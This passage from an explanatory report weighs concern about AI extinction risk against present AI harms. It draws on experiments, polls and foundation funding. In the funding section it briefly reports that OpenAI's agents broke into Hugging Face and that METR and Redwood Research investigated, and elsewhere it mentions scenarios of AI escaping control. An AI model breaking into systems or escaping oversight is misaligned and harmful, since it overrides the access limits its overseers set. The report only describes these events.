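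His principle is a convincing reply to *Nature*'s editors, who wanted people to stop talking about doomsday. It is less useful to the foundation choosing between A and B, because a risk that deserves serious attention may still not deserve the next grant.

### Present harms first

People who put present harms first often object to making the comparison at all, because the victims of these harms are known and have a claim against whoever hurt them. The Dutch tax authority, for example, owed money to the families it had wrongly accused of fraud. It could not have justified giving that money to a charity instead, even if the charity would have saved more lives with it.

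In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a 2025 position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp argue that benefits to some people cannot simply outweigh violations of other people's basic rights. They think expected-value calculations look neutral but favour whatever is easy to count. Multiplying deaths by probabilities is much easier than doing the same with dignity, so these calculations tend to leave dignity out.

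Converting an injustice into an equivalent number of deaths does not solve the problem of comparing it with a catastrophe. At $10 million per statistical life, the $450 million a year that Bartlett and colleagues attributed to discrimination in mortgage pricing equals about 45 deaths a year. The number would be the same if lenders had overcharged borrowers of all races at random by the same total, so it leaves out the discrimination itself.

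Another reason to start with present harms is that people can check whether a remedy works. Obermeyer and colleagues studied biased hospital software, and when the manufacturer changed what the software predicted, the researchers could measure how much of the bias had gone. If humanity still exists in 2100, nobody will be able to tell whether programme B was the reason. Without such feedback, a field can pursue a bad idea for decades.

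It is also easier to hold someone responsible for present harms. Müller and Spielkamp complain that in many debates, people treat superintelligence as inevitable and discuss only how to align it with human values. They would rather ask what kinds of AI people want, who should develop them and under what conditions. This is a fair criticism of companies that describe their own plans as inevitable, but it does not apply to campaigners who want governments to ban superintelligence.

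Critics also doubt the probability estimates. Swoboda and colleagues report that Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute has called the idea that AI could escape control and destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". Müller and Spielkamp object that surveys of AI researchers collect personal judgements, whereas anyone can test the probability of heads by tossing a coin repeatedly. They also argue that multiplying even a 1% chance of catastrophe by an almost unlimited number of future people will always outweigh any present concern.

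Philosophers call an extreme form of this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. You don't believe him, but however small a chance you give his story, he can promise a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. A method for weighing risks is flawed if following it means handing over the wallet.

Price replies that decisions about risk often depend on rough expert judgement, because doing nothing is also a choice. He adds that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is true of the overall risk, but a single programme can still make only a tiny difference to it, as programme B does.

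Governments do act on tiny differences in risk. If a new type of road barrier lowers each driver's chance of dying by 1 in 10,000 and 10 million people drive, it will save about 1,000 lives. That estimate is almost certainly close because the drivers' risks are mostly independent. B's one-in-a-million effect is a single bet that will almost certainly save nobody, so someone can consistently support the barrier and reject B. But caution can lead to either choice, depending on whether a person most fears wasting the money, which favors A, or the worst outcome, which favors B.

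The argument from justice is strongest against whoever caused the harm. The company behind Grok has obligations to the women in its fake images that an uninvolved foundation does not have. Rights can also be a reason to worry about catastrophe. The law punishes reckless driving even when the driver hits nobody, and a company that took a 1% chance of killing everyone would wrong people alive today for much the same reason. However, the natural response would be to stop the company rather than fund more research.

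### Taking both seriously

Müller and Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch take long-term risks seriously as well as present harms, and agree that future people matter. They object to making superintelligence the sole focus, and to methods that let it override everything else. They propose building institutions that can deal with both kinds of danger. For instance, they want systematic assessments of how AI systems affect people's basic rights. AlgorithmWatch has also tested whether chatbots' safeguards against false election information protect regional candidates in Germany.

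Müller and Spielkamp also suggest that present harms could lead to catastrophe. Human rights violations might weaken democracy, and countries with weak democracies might then fail to cooperate against a threat to everyone's existence. They consider this about as plausible a route to the collapse of civilisation as misalignment. This route is worth investigating, but they give no more evidence for its probability than the longtermists give for misalignment.

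Their criticism is most convincing against calculations that count trillions of unborn people. It is much weaker against Shulman and Thornley or Jones, who can justify large budgets without counting anyone not yet born. Müller and Spielkamp say that longtermists cannot treat present harms as comparably important without giving up their method. But Shulman and Thornley propose that longtermists accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis in politics, so that projects to prevent or survive a catastrophe would have to pass the same test as a new road. Governments would then pay for projects that mainly help the distant future only as much as voters wanted. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year, that would raise $1.65 billion annually, enough for large shelters from which survivors could rebuild.

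Häggström (2024), a mathematician whose own work has mostly been on AI safety, thinks a core issue is whether the existential risk is real. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, he responds to Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the AI industry, who has called the risk "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". He writes that if she is right, there is a strong case for moving resources to present harms, but if she is wrong, trying to silence AI safety researchers is a serious mistake.

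He is right that much depends on this, and that critics who dismiss the danger should explain what is wrong with the argument for it. But answering that question would not determine how to spend the money. Two people who agree on a 5% chance of catastrophe could still disagree about programme B, because one thinks the research will help and the other thinks it will not. Research could even raise the risk if it made companies confident enough to build something they otherwise would not.

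Häggström still accepts the argument from future generations but no longer likes using it in public. He thinks that if AI might kill us and our families within years, appealing to people thousands of years from now is unnecessary and may make the danger sound less urgent. He wants people worried about present harms and people worried about superintelligence to unite against those who see regulation as the main threat.

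### What the next budget buys

A funder usually has to decide where to put the next grant, and that depends on how much good the grant would add to what others are already doing. Funders rarely have to choose between solving all of one problem and all of the other, though both camps often argue about which problem is more important overall.

Shulman and Thornley give an example of why extra spending often achieves less than earlier spending. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered germ infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance and early detection would halve the second. Whichever measure comes first lowers the total risk by half a percentage point, but the other then lowers it by only a quarter of a point, because there is less risk left to remove.

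The same could happen in the invented example. Suppose the foundation now has four equal budgets. Each additional budget spent on B has half the effect of the one before, while each budget spent on A saves 2,000 lives.

| Budget | Extra lives saved by B, in expectation | Extra lives saved by A |
|---|---|---|
| First | 8,200 | 2,000 |
| Second | 4,100 | 2,000 |
| Third | 2,050 | 2,000 |
| Fourth | 1,025 | 2,000 |

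The foundation saves the most lives in expectation by giving B the first three budgets and A the fourth. By the fourth budget, the most useful research is already funded, even though extinction would be just as terrible. If other donors had already given B three such budgets, the foundation should choose A from the start. The best use of the next grant therefore depends on how much people already spend on each problem.

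Work on present harms should also be judged by what it would add. Employers may learn very little from another study that changes the names on job applications, whereas hardly anyone outside the companies that run recommendation algorithms has tested them on teenagers. The seriousness of bias is not enough reason to fund the first study, just as the prospect of extinction is not enough reason to fund every project proposed to prevent it.

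### Disagreements about facts and about values

Several of these disputes are about facts, even when people argue about them in moral terms. Whittaker and Häggström disagree about whether a danger exists. Thorstad and the longtermists he criticises both give value to future lives in their calculations, and differ mainly over how many there will be. The distraction claim is also factual, because it is about cause and effect.

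Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts, and no experiment could settle them. Suppose everyone agrees that A saves exactly 2,000 lives and B lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. Someone who wants to save as many living people as possible, on average, will choose B, while someone who refuses to bet on million-to-one odds will choose A. If the foundation made its money by selling the faulty hospital software, a person who cares most about justice will insist on A whatever the figures for B.

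These values are not always firm. In one survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of people thought human extinction was uniquely bad compared with a disaster that killed almost everyone. The share was 50% among people prompted to think about the long-term consequences, and 77% among those asked to suppose that life in the future would be much better than today.

A single number can also depend on both facts and values. Shulman and Thornley reduced the benefits of their measures by 7% for each year of waiting. At 3%, the $646 billion would be about $945 billion. Part of the case for a higher rate is factual, because money that a government doesn't spend now could earn a return elsewhere. The rest is a judgement that saving a life in ten years' time is worth less than saving one today.

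## Does fear of extinction lower public concern about present harms?

In 2024, two political scientists ran experiments with more than 10,000 people to test whether fear of extinction distracts the public from present harms. Search records and polls give rougher evidence of what happened to public concern when warnings of extinction filled the news in 2023 and again in September 2026.

### A finite pool of worry

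The psychologist Elke Weber suggested in 2006 that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that when one fear grows, others shrink, even if the dangers behind them haven't changed. She drew on research with Argentine farmers, whose worries about the weather and about politics moved in opposite directions. If the same is true of AI, someone alarmed by a warning that AI could kill us all will worry less about biased loan decisions.

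Most tests of the idea that people have a finite pool of worry concern climate change. Kahn and Kotchen found in 2011 that when unemployment rose in an American state, people there searched Google less for "global warming" and more for "unemployment". They also became less likely to say that global warming was happening. These results fit the idea, but a recession also gives people a reason to oppose expensive climate policies, and some may adjust their beliefs to match.

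Covid-19 was a better test because it frightened almost everyone at once. Evensen and colleagues surveyed more than 1,800 people in Britain in April 2019 and June 2020, and found little sign that the pandemic had reduced concern about climate change. In a 2023 study, Sisco, Weber and colleagues looked at worry and attention separately. As attention to Covid-19 rose, attention to climate change fell, for example in what people posted on Twitter. But people who worried more about the pandemic also tended to worry more about the climate.

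Attention therefore seems limited in a way that worry is not. The distraction claim could still be right about what people read and discuss, even if it is wrong about what they fear. AI also differs from these cases because both dangers come from the same technology. A person who comes to believe that AI could overpower humanity may find it easier to believe that it could take their job.

### The headline experiments

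*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments on whether such narratives make people worry less about AI's present harms. The experiments ran between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Nobody took part in more than one. The researchers registered their hypotheses before seeing the results.

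One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with a short introduction. A second group read about present harms and a third about AI's benefits, while a control group read nothing. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

In the first study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second, they rated how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how significant their impact would be if they happened. The third study asked for all three ratings.

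In the third study, participants in every group rated present harms as more likely than existential catastrophe and thought AI more capable of causing them. These ratings don't necessarily mean that participants worried more about present harms, since people can fear an unlikely event more than a likely one. Participants also rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally, which is surprising if an existential catastrophe would end humanity. A scale from 1 to 10 may be too narrow to capture the difference.

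The extinction headlines made AI seem more capable of causing existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of present harms.

| Rating of present harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
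| AI's capability of causing them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability of causing them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happen | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happen | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses and could expect three or four p-values to fall below 0.05 by luck alone, so they adjusted the p-values upwards.

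Six of the seven changes are increases, although only one is clearly distinguishable from chance. The exception is in the second study, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower. That result looked strong before the adjustment and narrowly missed the usual cutoff after it. But a p-value of 0.051 is hardly weaker evidence than one of 0.049, so the distraction claim can't be ruled out.

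The third study found no such fall. Its p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so its result is hard to reconcile with a drop of 0.42. A simple average of the two estimates is a fall of about 0.16, which is small enough to be due to chance. But half the participants in the second study were British and everyone in the third was American, so the third study could have missed an effect confined to Britain.

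If the fall was real, it may have been a contrast effect. Biased hiring software seems less serious to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. In the same study, the extinction headlines seemed, if anything, to make people think present harms were more likely. People may have been ranking the two dangers without caring less about present harms.

Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence that fear of extinction distracts people from present harms. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

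### From five headlines to months of coverage

Participants read the headlines once and answered soon afterwards. Months of similar coverage might have a larger effect, or people might stop reacting to it. The control group had also lived through 2023, when the media widely reported the open letter calling for a pause and the statement on extinction. If that coverage had already lowered concern about present harms, it would have done so in every group, so comparing the groups would not show it.

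The design also removed most of the competition for attention. Hoes and Gilardi gave extinction headlines to people who would otherwise have read nothing, whereas a newspaper that puts extinction on its front page has to move another story off it. They then asked everyone about present harms, which reminded them of those harms. Someone who rates bias 8 out of 10 when asked may not think about it again for a year. Ethan Mollick's complaint that the apocalypse gets too much attention is about what people discuss unprompted, so these experiments barely test it.

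These surveys are even weaker evidence about legislators. Committees have limited time for hearings, so legislators must choose between dangers that a survey participant could rate equally high. They also hear from lobbyists and party leaders, and may drop a subject that voters still care about.

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and prominent critic of exaggerated claims about AI, said when the study appeared that he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished the effect on individual opinions, which Hoes and Gilardi tested, from the effect on the coalitions that lobby governments. He thought that events since 2023 had not supported the worry about coalitions either.

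### Attention in 2023

An analysis from late 2023 looked for signs outside experiments that discussion of extinction was distracting people from present harms, after extinction had suddenly become a mainstream subject that spring. Its author, who works in AI governance and is closer to the AI safety camp than to AI ethics, used five kinds of evidence and considered each weak on its own.

The most detailed part used Google searches from January 2022 onwards. A simple count would mislead, because the release of ChatGPT increased interest in nearly everything to do with AI. The author therefore used a statistical model that tried to separate the effect of interest in extinction from the effect of interest in AI generally:

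interest in a topic = a × interest in extinction from AI + b × interest in AI + everything else

The number *a* is the estimated effect of interest in extinction on interest in a given topic. If *a* is 0.3, a rise of one standard deviation in interest in extinction raises interest in that topic by 0.3 standard deviations. A negative number would suggest that interest in extinction distracts people from the topic.

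For ten of the 14 topics, people and organisations, including "algorithmic bias" (+0.2, with a plausible range from −0.03 to +0.39), the estimate could not be distinguished from zero. Two estimates were clearly positive, those for Emily Bender (+0.4), who co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, and the Algorithmic Justice League (+0.3), which campaigns against biased AI.

The clearest negative estimate was for copyright, at −0.3 (range −0.44 to −0.10), though the author pointed out that people search for copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI. The estimate for "AI ethics" was slightly negative, at −0.1, and its range just excluded zero. Yet after the spring of 2023, searches for copyright were 1.3 standard deviations above their earlier level, and searches for AI ethics were 1.0 above. If talk of extinction did divert some interest from these topics, other causes more than offset it.

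The model gives the true effect only if nothing except general interest in AI affects both kinds of search at once, which the author acknowledged is unlikely. For example, journalists reporting the call for a pause also reported Bender's objections to it, so the same articles probably sent readers to search for both. The positive figure may show only that the dispute drew attention to both sides. The author checked the model on well-known AI safety researchers, who ought to benefit from interest in extinction. Most did, but the estimate for one was −0.1, which suggests that estimates of that size mean little.

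Critics who focus on present harms also gained Twitter followers at least as fast during and after the coverage of extinction risk as before it, and Bender, Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker each had a sudden jump around that time. Again, this measures interest in the critics rather than public concern about present harms, and some of the new followers may have been interested in the argument about extinction.

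The grants are more informative, because they paid for work on present harms. In October 2023 Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, warned that playing down existing harms in favour of hypothetical ones diverts resources and legislators' attention. Two months earlier, the Ford Foundation had given her organisation $1.33 million over three years. Its previous large grant, in 2021, was $570,000 over five years, so the annual amount almost quadrupled. Ford's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by Timnit Gebru, rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. On 1 November ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms.

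These grants show that funding did not suddenly collapse, but they do not refute Buolamwini, because the foundations might have given even more if nobody had been talking about extinction. Foundations also take months to approve a grant, so some of the decisions may have been under way before the spring. Talk of extinction may instead have increased funding for present harms, since alarm about one AI risk may have persuaded foundations to spend more on all of them.

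The author's main evidence that fear of extinction had not crowded out present harms in policy was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as more extreme dangers. Members of Congress had also introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference. The author counted the British government's AI Safety Summit in November as evidence of crowding out, because three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk and only one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers replied that existing international talks and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms. The author considered the summit weaker evidence than the executive order, because international meetings naturally favour global dangers.

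Finally, people who reject the distraction claim sometimes draw a comparison with environmentalism, where nobody says climate change distracts from the loss of habitats or birds. The author was not convinced, partly because few environmentalists care about only one of these, whereas many people worried about biased AI think the danger of extinction is imaginary. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, and one could reasonably ask whether climate change has taken attention from it. The share of deaths from air pollution has fallen over the past three decades, but it might have fallen faster without climate change on the agenda.

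The author came to think that both sides would do better to discuss how large each danger is than to argue about whether one distracts from the other. This is close to Häggström's view.

If one concern displaces another, this should be easiest to see in news coverage, because a front page has a fixed size. In 2017, Fast and Horvitz examined 30 years of *New York Times* articles and found that worries about losing control of AI, about its ethics and about its effect on work had all grown in recent years, so these concerns were not obviously competing. But the articles they studied predate ChatGPT, and total coverage of AI was rising, so each concern could get more space without taking any from the others.

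Hoes and Gilardi cite Roe and Perkins's study of British headlines from 2023 as evidence that alarmist coverage of AI often echoes the themes of existential risk. A study of headlines from one period can show that they were alarming, but not which stories they replaced. That would require counting stories about bias, jobs and children in the same newspapers before and after a burst of warnings, and adjusting for the total amount of AI news. As of September 2026, no such count seems to exist.

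### Polls after the warnings of September 2026

Several organisations polled Americans within weeks of the September warnings. Measuring a change also requires an earlier poll with the same question, and Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on opinions about AI are rare.

In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. The figure had been 55% in March (Roser, 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*). The two-point difference could easily be chance, since the March poll surveyed about 1,400 people. In September, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, so widespread fear of extinction had not noticeably reduced the expectation of everyday harm.

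Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity while 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Respondents were asked to choose between the two, so the results don't show whether one fear reduces the other.

Most people wanted protection from both kinds of harm when they did not have to choose. In a poll conducted from 24 to 28 September for the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, about eight in ten adults said the government should give high priority to keeping AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota, said his greatest concern was the loss of jobs, including his own, and that he could picture self-driving trucks running on the motorway day and night (Ortutay and Sanders,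 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

In October, extinction still ranked below more familiar dangers. Pollsters asked 2,545 adults which consequences of AI were a "high risk", and ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) gives the results:

| Possible consequence | Share who called it a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
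| Loss of many jobs | 65% |
| People losing the ability to decide without AI | 62% |
| Greater economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

Some of these are forecasts too, so the table does not neatly separate present harms from future ones. It does show that people were still thinking about jobs after a month of warnings.

Concern about jobs had been growing before September. Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in June 2026, with smaller rises in every older age group. In May, nearly eight in ten adults expected job losses over the next decade, according to Semafor. The October figure of 65% is lower, but this doesn't show that concern fell, because expecting fewer jobs is a much weaker opinion than seeing a high risk that many will disappear.

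Comparing polls from different organisations can produce a false trend. YouGov (2026) reported in May that 71% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and the poll for the Associated Press found 64% in September. Differences in how the two organisations recruit and question people are a more likely explanation for the gap than a fall in concern after several weeks of warnings about extinction.

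Comparing groups of people avoids some of these problems. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. If people had a fixed amount of worry, liberals should have become less concerned about other harms, at least relative to conservatives. The title of a September Pew report cited by Roser describes Democrats as "now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact on jobs". In the October poll, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of extinction (40% to 24%) and of greater inequality (66% to 36%).

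This does not show that fear of extinction causes concern about inequality. Democrats may distrust both the AI companies and a president who has dismissed the warnings, and that distrust could increase every kind of worry. Still, a finite pool of worry would produce the opposite pattern.

Opinion over time does not fit the prediction either. According to Gallup (2026), the share of Americans who believe AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. It was lowest in 2025, when officials had turned away from the risk of extinction. But Gallup asked about harm in general, so some of those who saw more harm than good may have had extinction in mind. It also ran the 2026 survey in May, before the warnings.

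In the spring, 57% of the British public already expected AI to cause widespread unemployment, according to King's College London. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing concern after a week of warnings in September.

Bias and children's safety are harder to judge. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI make the final decision on hiring, loans, parole or priority for a medical procedure without human supervision. Around half would not allow AI in those decisions at all. Some may fear discrimination, while others may want a person to answer for the result. On children, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found widespread concern about AI's effect on the youngest generation, but the survey took place more than a year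 before the warnings.

No pollster seems to have asked the same question about bias or about children both shortly before and shortly after September 2026, so nobody can say whether those concerns rose or fell. Even matching polls about children would be hard to interpret, because Meta's trial over harm to young users and the settlement that ended it had been in the news not long before.

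## Do the two agendas compete for money and staff?

Polls measure what people worry about, but not where donors would have sent money if nobody had warned of extinction. The largest AI safety donors now give far more than the best-known coalition that funds work on AI in everyday life. That gap alone doesn't prove that warnings of extinction drew money away from present harms, because those donors might never have funded that work. Better evidence would come from what donors stopped funding as they gave more to AI safety, and from why companies closed the teams that worked on each problem.

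### What the totals include

The biggest donor to AI safety is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide for grant seekers, estimates what Coefficient and twelve other funders give. It also covers the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI. Ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla, launched a coalition called Humanity AI in October 2025 to give the public more say over AI.

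| Funder | Amount | Period | What the money is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | 2025 | AI safety and some other catastrophic risks |
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion (expected) | 2026 | AI safety |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million (expected) | 2026 | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and young people |
| Humanity AI | $500 million (pledged) | Five years | Democracy, labour, education, culture and security |

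The $409 million combines $324 million from Coefficient's AI fund with $85 million from a fund for catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives a lower figure of $351 million for 2025, which covers technical safety research, security and efforts to bring more people into the field, but not biosecurity.

The OpenAI Foundation's total is harder to interpret. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* describes a programme that covers engineered pandemics, cyberattacks and control of AI models. The programme also pays for research on how AI affects young people, which partly concerns present harms. By November the foundation had not published a list of these grants, so outsiders couldn't tell how much each subject received.

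Some money also appears twice in Manifund's list, which includes both Coefficient and BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that makes its own grants and received $25.6 million from Coefficient over three years. Manifund judges such overlaps too small to change the overall picture.

Humanity AI's $500 million averages $100 million a year and includes grants that its members make separately. Each member has to fund only one of the five areas, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025). A foundation could therefore keep its promise by helping artists protect their work. The MacArthur Foundation lists automated decisions about credit and lending under security, along with driverless cars.

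The coalition announced the first grants from its shared fund in May 2026. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $8 million in awards, with the other $10 million reserved for a later competition. Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute received $500,000, as did the Pulitzer Center, to help journalists report on AI. A project that will begin with community meetings in libraries received $3 million. Humanity AI (2026) opened the $10 million competition in September for projects on education, work or culture, so a group that tests mortgage software for racial bias would struggle to qualify.

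Manifund's estimates for 13 funders add up to about $1.85 billion for 2026, more than 18 times Humanity AI's yearly average. That ratio exaggerates the funding gap between the two agendas, because it compares most of one field with a single coalition in the other. It also leaves out universities and civil-rights groups that study present harms with money not labeled as AI funding. But Coefficient alone expects to give ten times Humanity AI's yearly average.

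### Where the safety money came from

Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments rose from $168 million in 2024 to an expected $1 billion or more in 2026. Its funding for other causes, the first place to look for money diverted to AI safety, also grew. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) announced a large increase in Coefficient's support for health programmes in poor countries, and Coefficient reports spending significantly more on farm animal welfare.

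If Coefficient Giving had never heard of superintelligence, the money it spends on that risk would most likely have gone to children in poor countries rather than to AI ethics. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Smith (2026) asked its chief executive, Alexander Berger, why it did not invest more in American democracy. Berger replied that it does spend money in the United States, but that other problems are more neglected. By the same reasoning, work on biased lending in America, which regulators and universities have studied for decades, would have had trouble competing with malaria for funding.

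Other money came from new donors. In September 2026, the German technology investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million to AI safety, to be spent over three to seven years. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that in 2025 Coefficient directed more than $200 million from donors other than her and Moskovitz, though that figure covers all its causes, not only AI safety.

Work on present harms has kept its main supporters. Ford, which increased its grants to the organisations of two prominent critics in 2023, is a founding member of the Humanity AI coalition. Neither Manifund's bulletin nor the coalition's announcements describe a donor who abandoned one agenda for the other. But donors rarely announce what they have stopped funding, so some may have switched without saying so. The coalition's members may also have counted grants they would have made anyway.

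Critics have a stronger complaint about who decides what gets funded. In September 2026 Coefficient invited people to start new AI safety organisations, with potentially $200 million or more available to those that grow large. According to Manifund, Coefficient automatically filters out proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. A charity for families wrongly accused of fraud because of welfare software can't win that money, however good its application. Someone can think this is unfair without believing the money would otherwise have gone to those families.

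Some of the money for AI safety isn't reaching it. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient's AI teams, says that hiring one fewer person to assess proposals usually leaves millions of dollars unspent. While staff are the bottleneck, an extra dollar for AI safety may achieve little, which strengthens the case for giving it to something else.

### The giving expected from AI companies

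Much larger sums may follow. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that the company's charitable fund, its employees' pledges and its matching contributions could be worth $156 billion at $95 a share. A few days later the share price was $87.64 and the same commitments were worth about $144 billion. Each $1 change in the share price therefore changes their value by about $1.6 billion, more than the $1 billion that Manifund expects Coefficient to give to AI safety this year.

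Anthropic's seven founders have separately promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. The company's filing calls these promises "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*).

In May, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that OpenAI's and Anthropic's wealth would add about $370 billion to philanthropic assets. If donors spent a tenth of that each year, they would give $37 billion annually. But most large American foundations have to pay out only 5% a year, and at that rate donors would give half as much. The OpenAI Foundation is exempt from even that minimum because it is legally a public charity, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has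 Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). In June, the foundation planned to invest just over $1 billion within a year, less than 1% of the $130 billion it was worth in January.

Nobody knows how much of this money will go to AI safety, or to AI at all. The OpenAI Foundation's first $100 million programme was for medical research. The foundation has also spent $50 million on grants to community organisations and promised another $50 million in 2026, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. Anthropic has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs. If donors gave $37 billion a year and 1% went to work on present harms, that work would receive $370 million a year, almost four times Humanity AI's yearly average.

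### Critics who depend on AI wealth

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI brought in two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient the previous November. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that the next wave of such funding will come from shares in the companies these groups examine. If AI shares crashed, there would be less money for scrutiny at a time when more scrutiny was needed.

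This is a reasonable worry about the future, but Redwood's grant came from an organisation funded mainly by wealth from Facebook. A charity can also protect itself by selling AI shares and buying other investments. Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organisations, planned to press the OpenAI Foundation to do this. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, sees the connection as an advantage because the foundation has more to give away when the company succeeds.

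High share prices may threaten independence more than a crash would. A donor with a fortune in Anthropic shares would lose money if governments halted AI development, and so has a reason not to fund groups that demand a halt. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports the accusation and discloses that Coefficient is Transformer's main funder.

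Coefficient has since tried to remove that incentive. In October it announced that it would, by default, give the Against Malaria Foundation its stakes in the AI and biosecurity companies it invests in. Tuna and Moskovitz had already moved their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit. Among the groups that evaluate AI, METR refuses money from AI companies and their executives, while Epoch AI accepts it from large laboratories. Neither Coefficient's arrangement nor METR's policy fully solves the problem. METR, for example, still needs the companies' permission to test their unreleased models.

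Organisations concerned with present harms are also tempted to accept money from the AI industry. PICO California, a network of community and religious groups, belongs to the Eyes on OpenAI coalition and accepted $450,000 from the OpenAI Foundation. PICO's director said the network would stay in the coalition and keep pressing the foundation to give more. Other critics have called a $2 million OpenAI programme for research on AI's harms "grantwashing" because they fear that small grants create conflicts of interest for researchers who might otherwise work independently.

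### Public research funding

Public programmes are much smaller. The US National Science Foundation ran a $10.9 million AI safety programme with Open Philanthropy, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. For the foundation's fairness programme, launched in 2019, Amazon agreed to pay half of a planned $20 million over three years. In Britain, the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has a pooled fund of more than £27 million, whose backers include Anthropic and OpenAI. These programmes cover different years and have different rules, so they can't show which agenda governments favour overall.

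Recent US government decisions have hurt both agendas. *Wired* reported in March 2025 that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it sought in outside research partners. In April, the National Science Foundation began cancelling grants related to diversity and misinformation. The administration made these decisions because it considered the research ideological, not because of concern about superintelligence.

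Britain provides better support for the distraction claim. When the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute would focus instead on security problems, including weapons and cyberattacks but also fraud and child abuse, which AI already makes worse. The change therefore moved attention away from one present harm, but not all of that attention went to future harms.

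### Who hires the researchers

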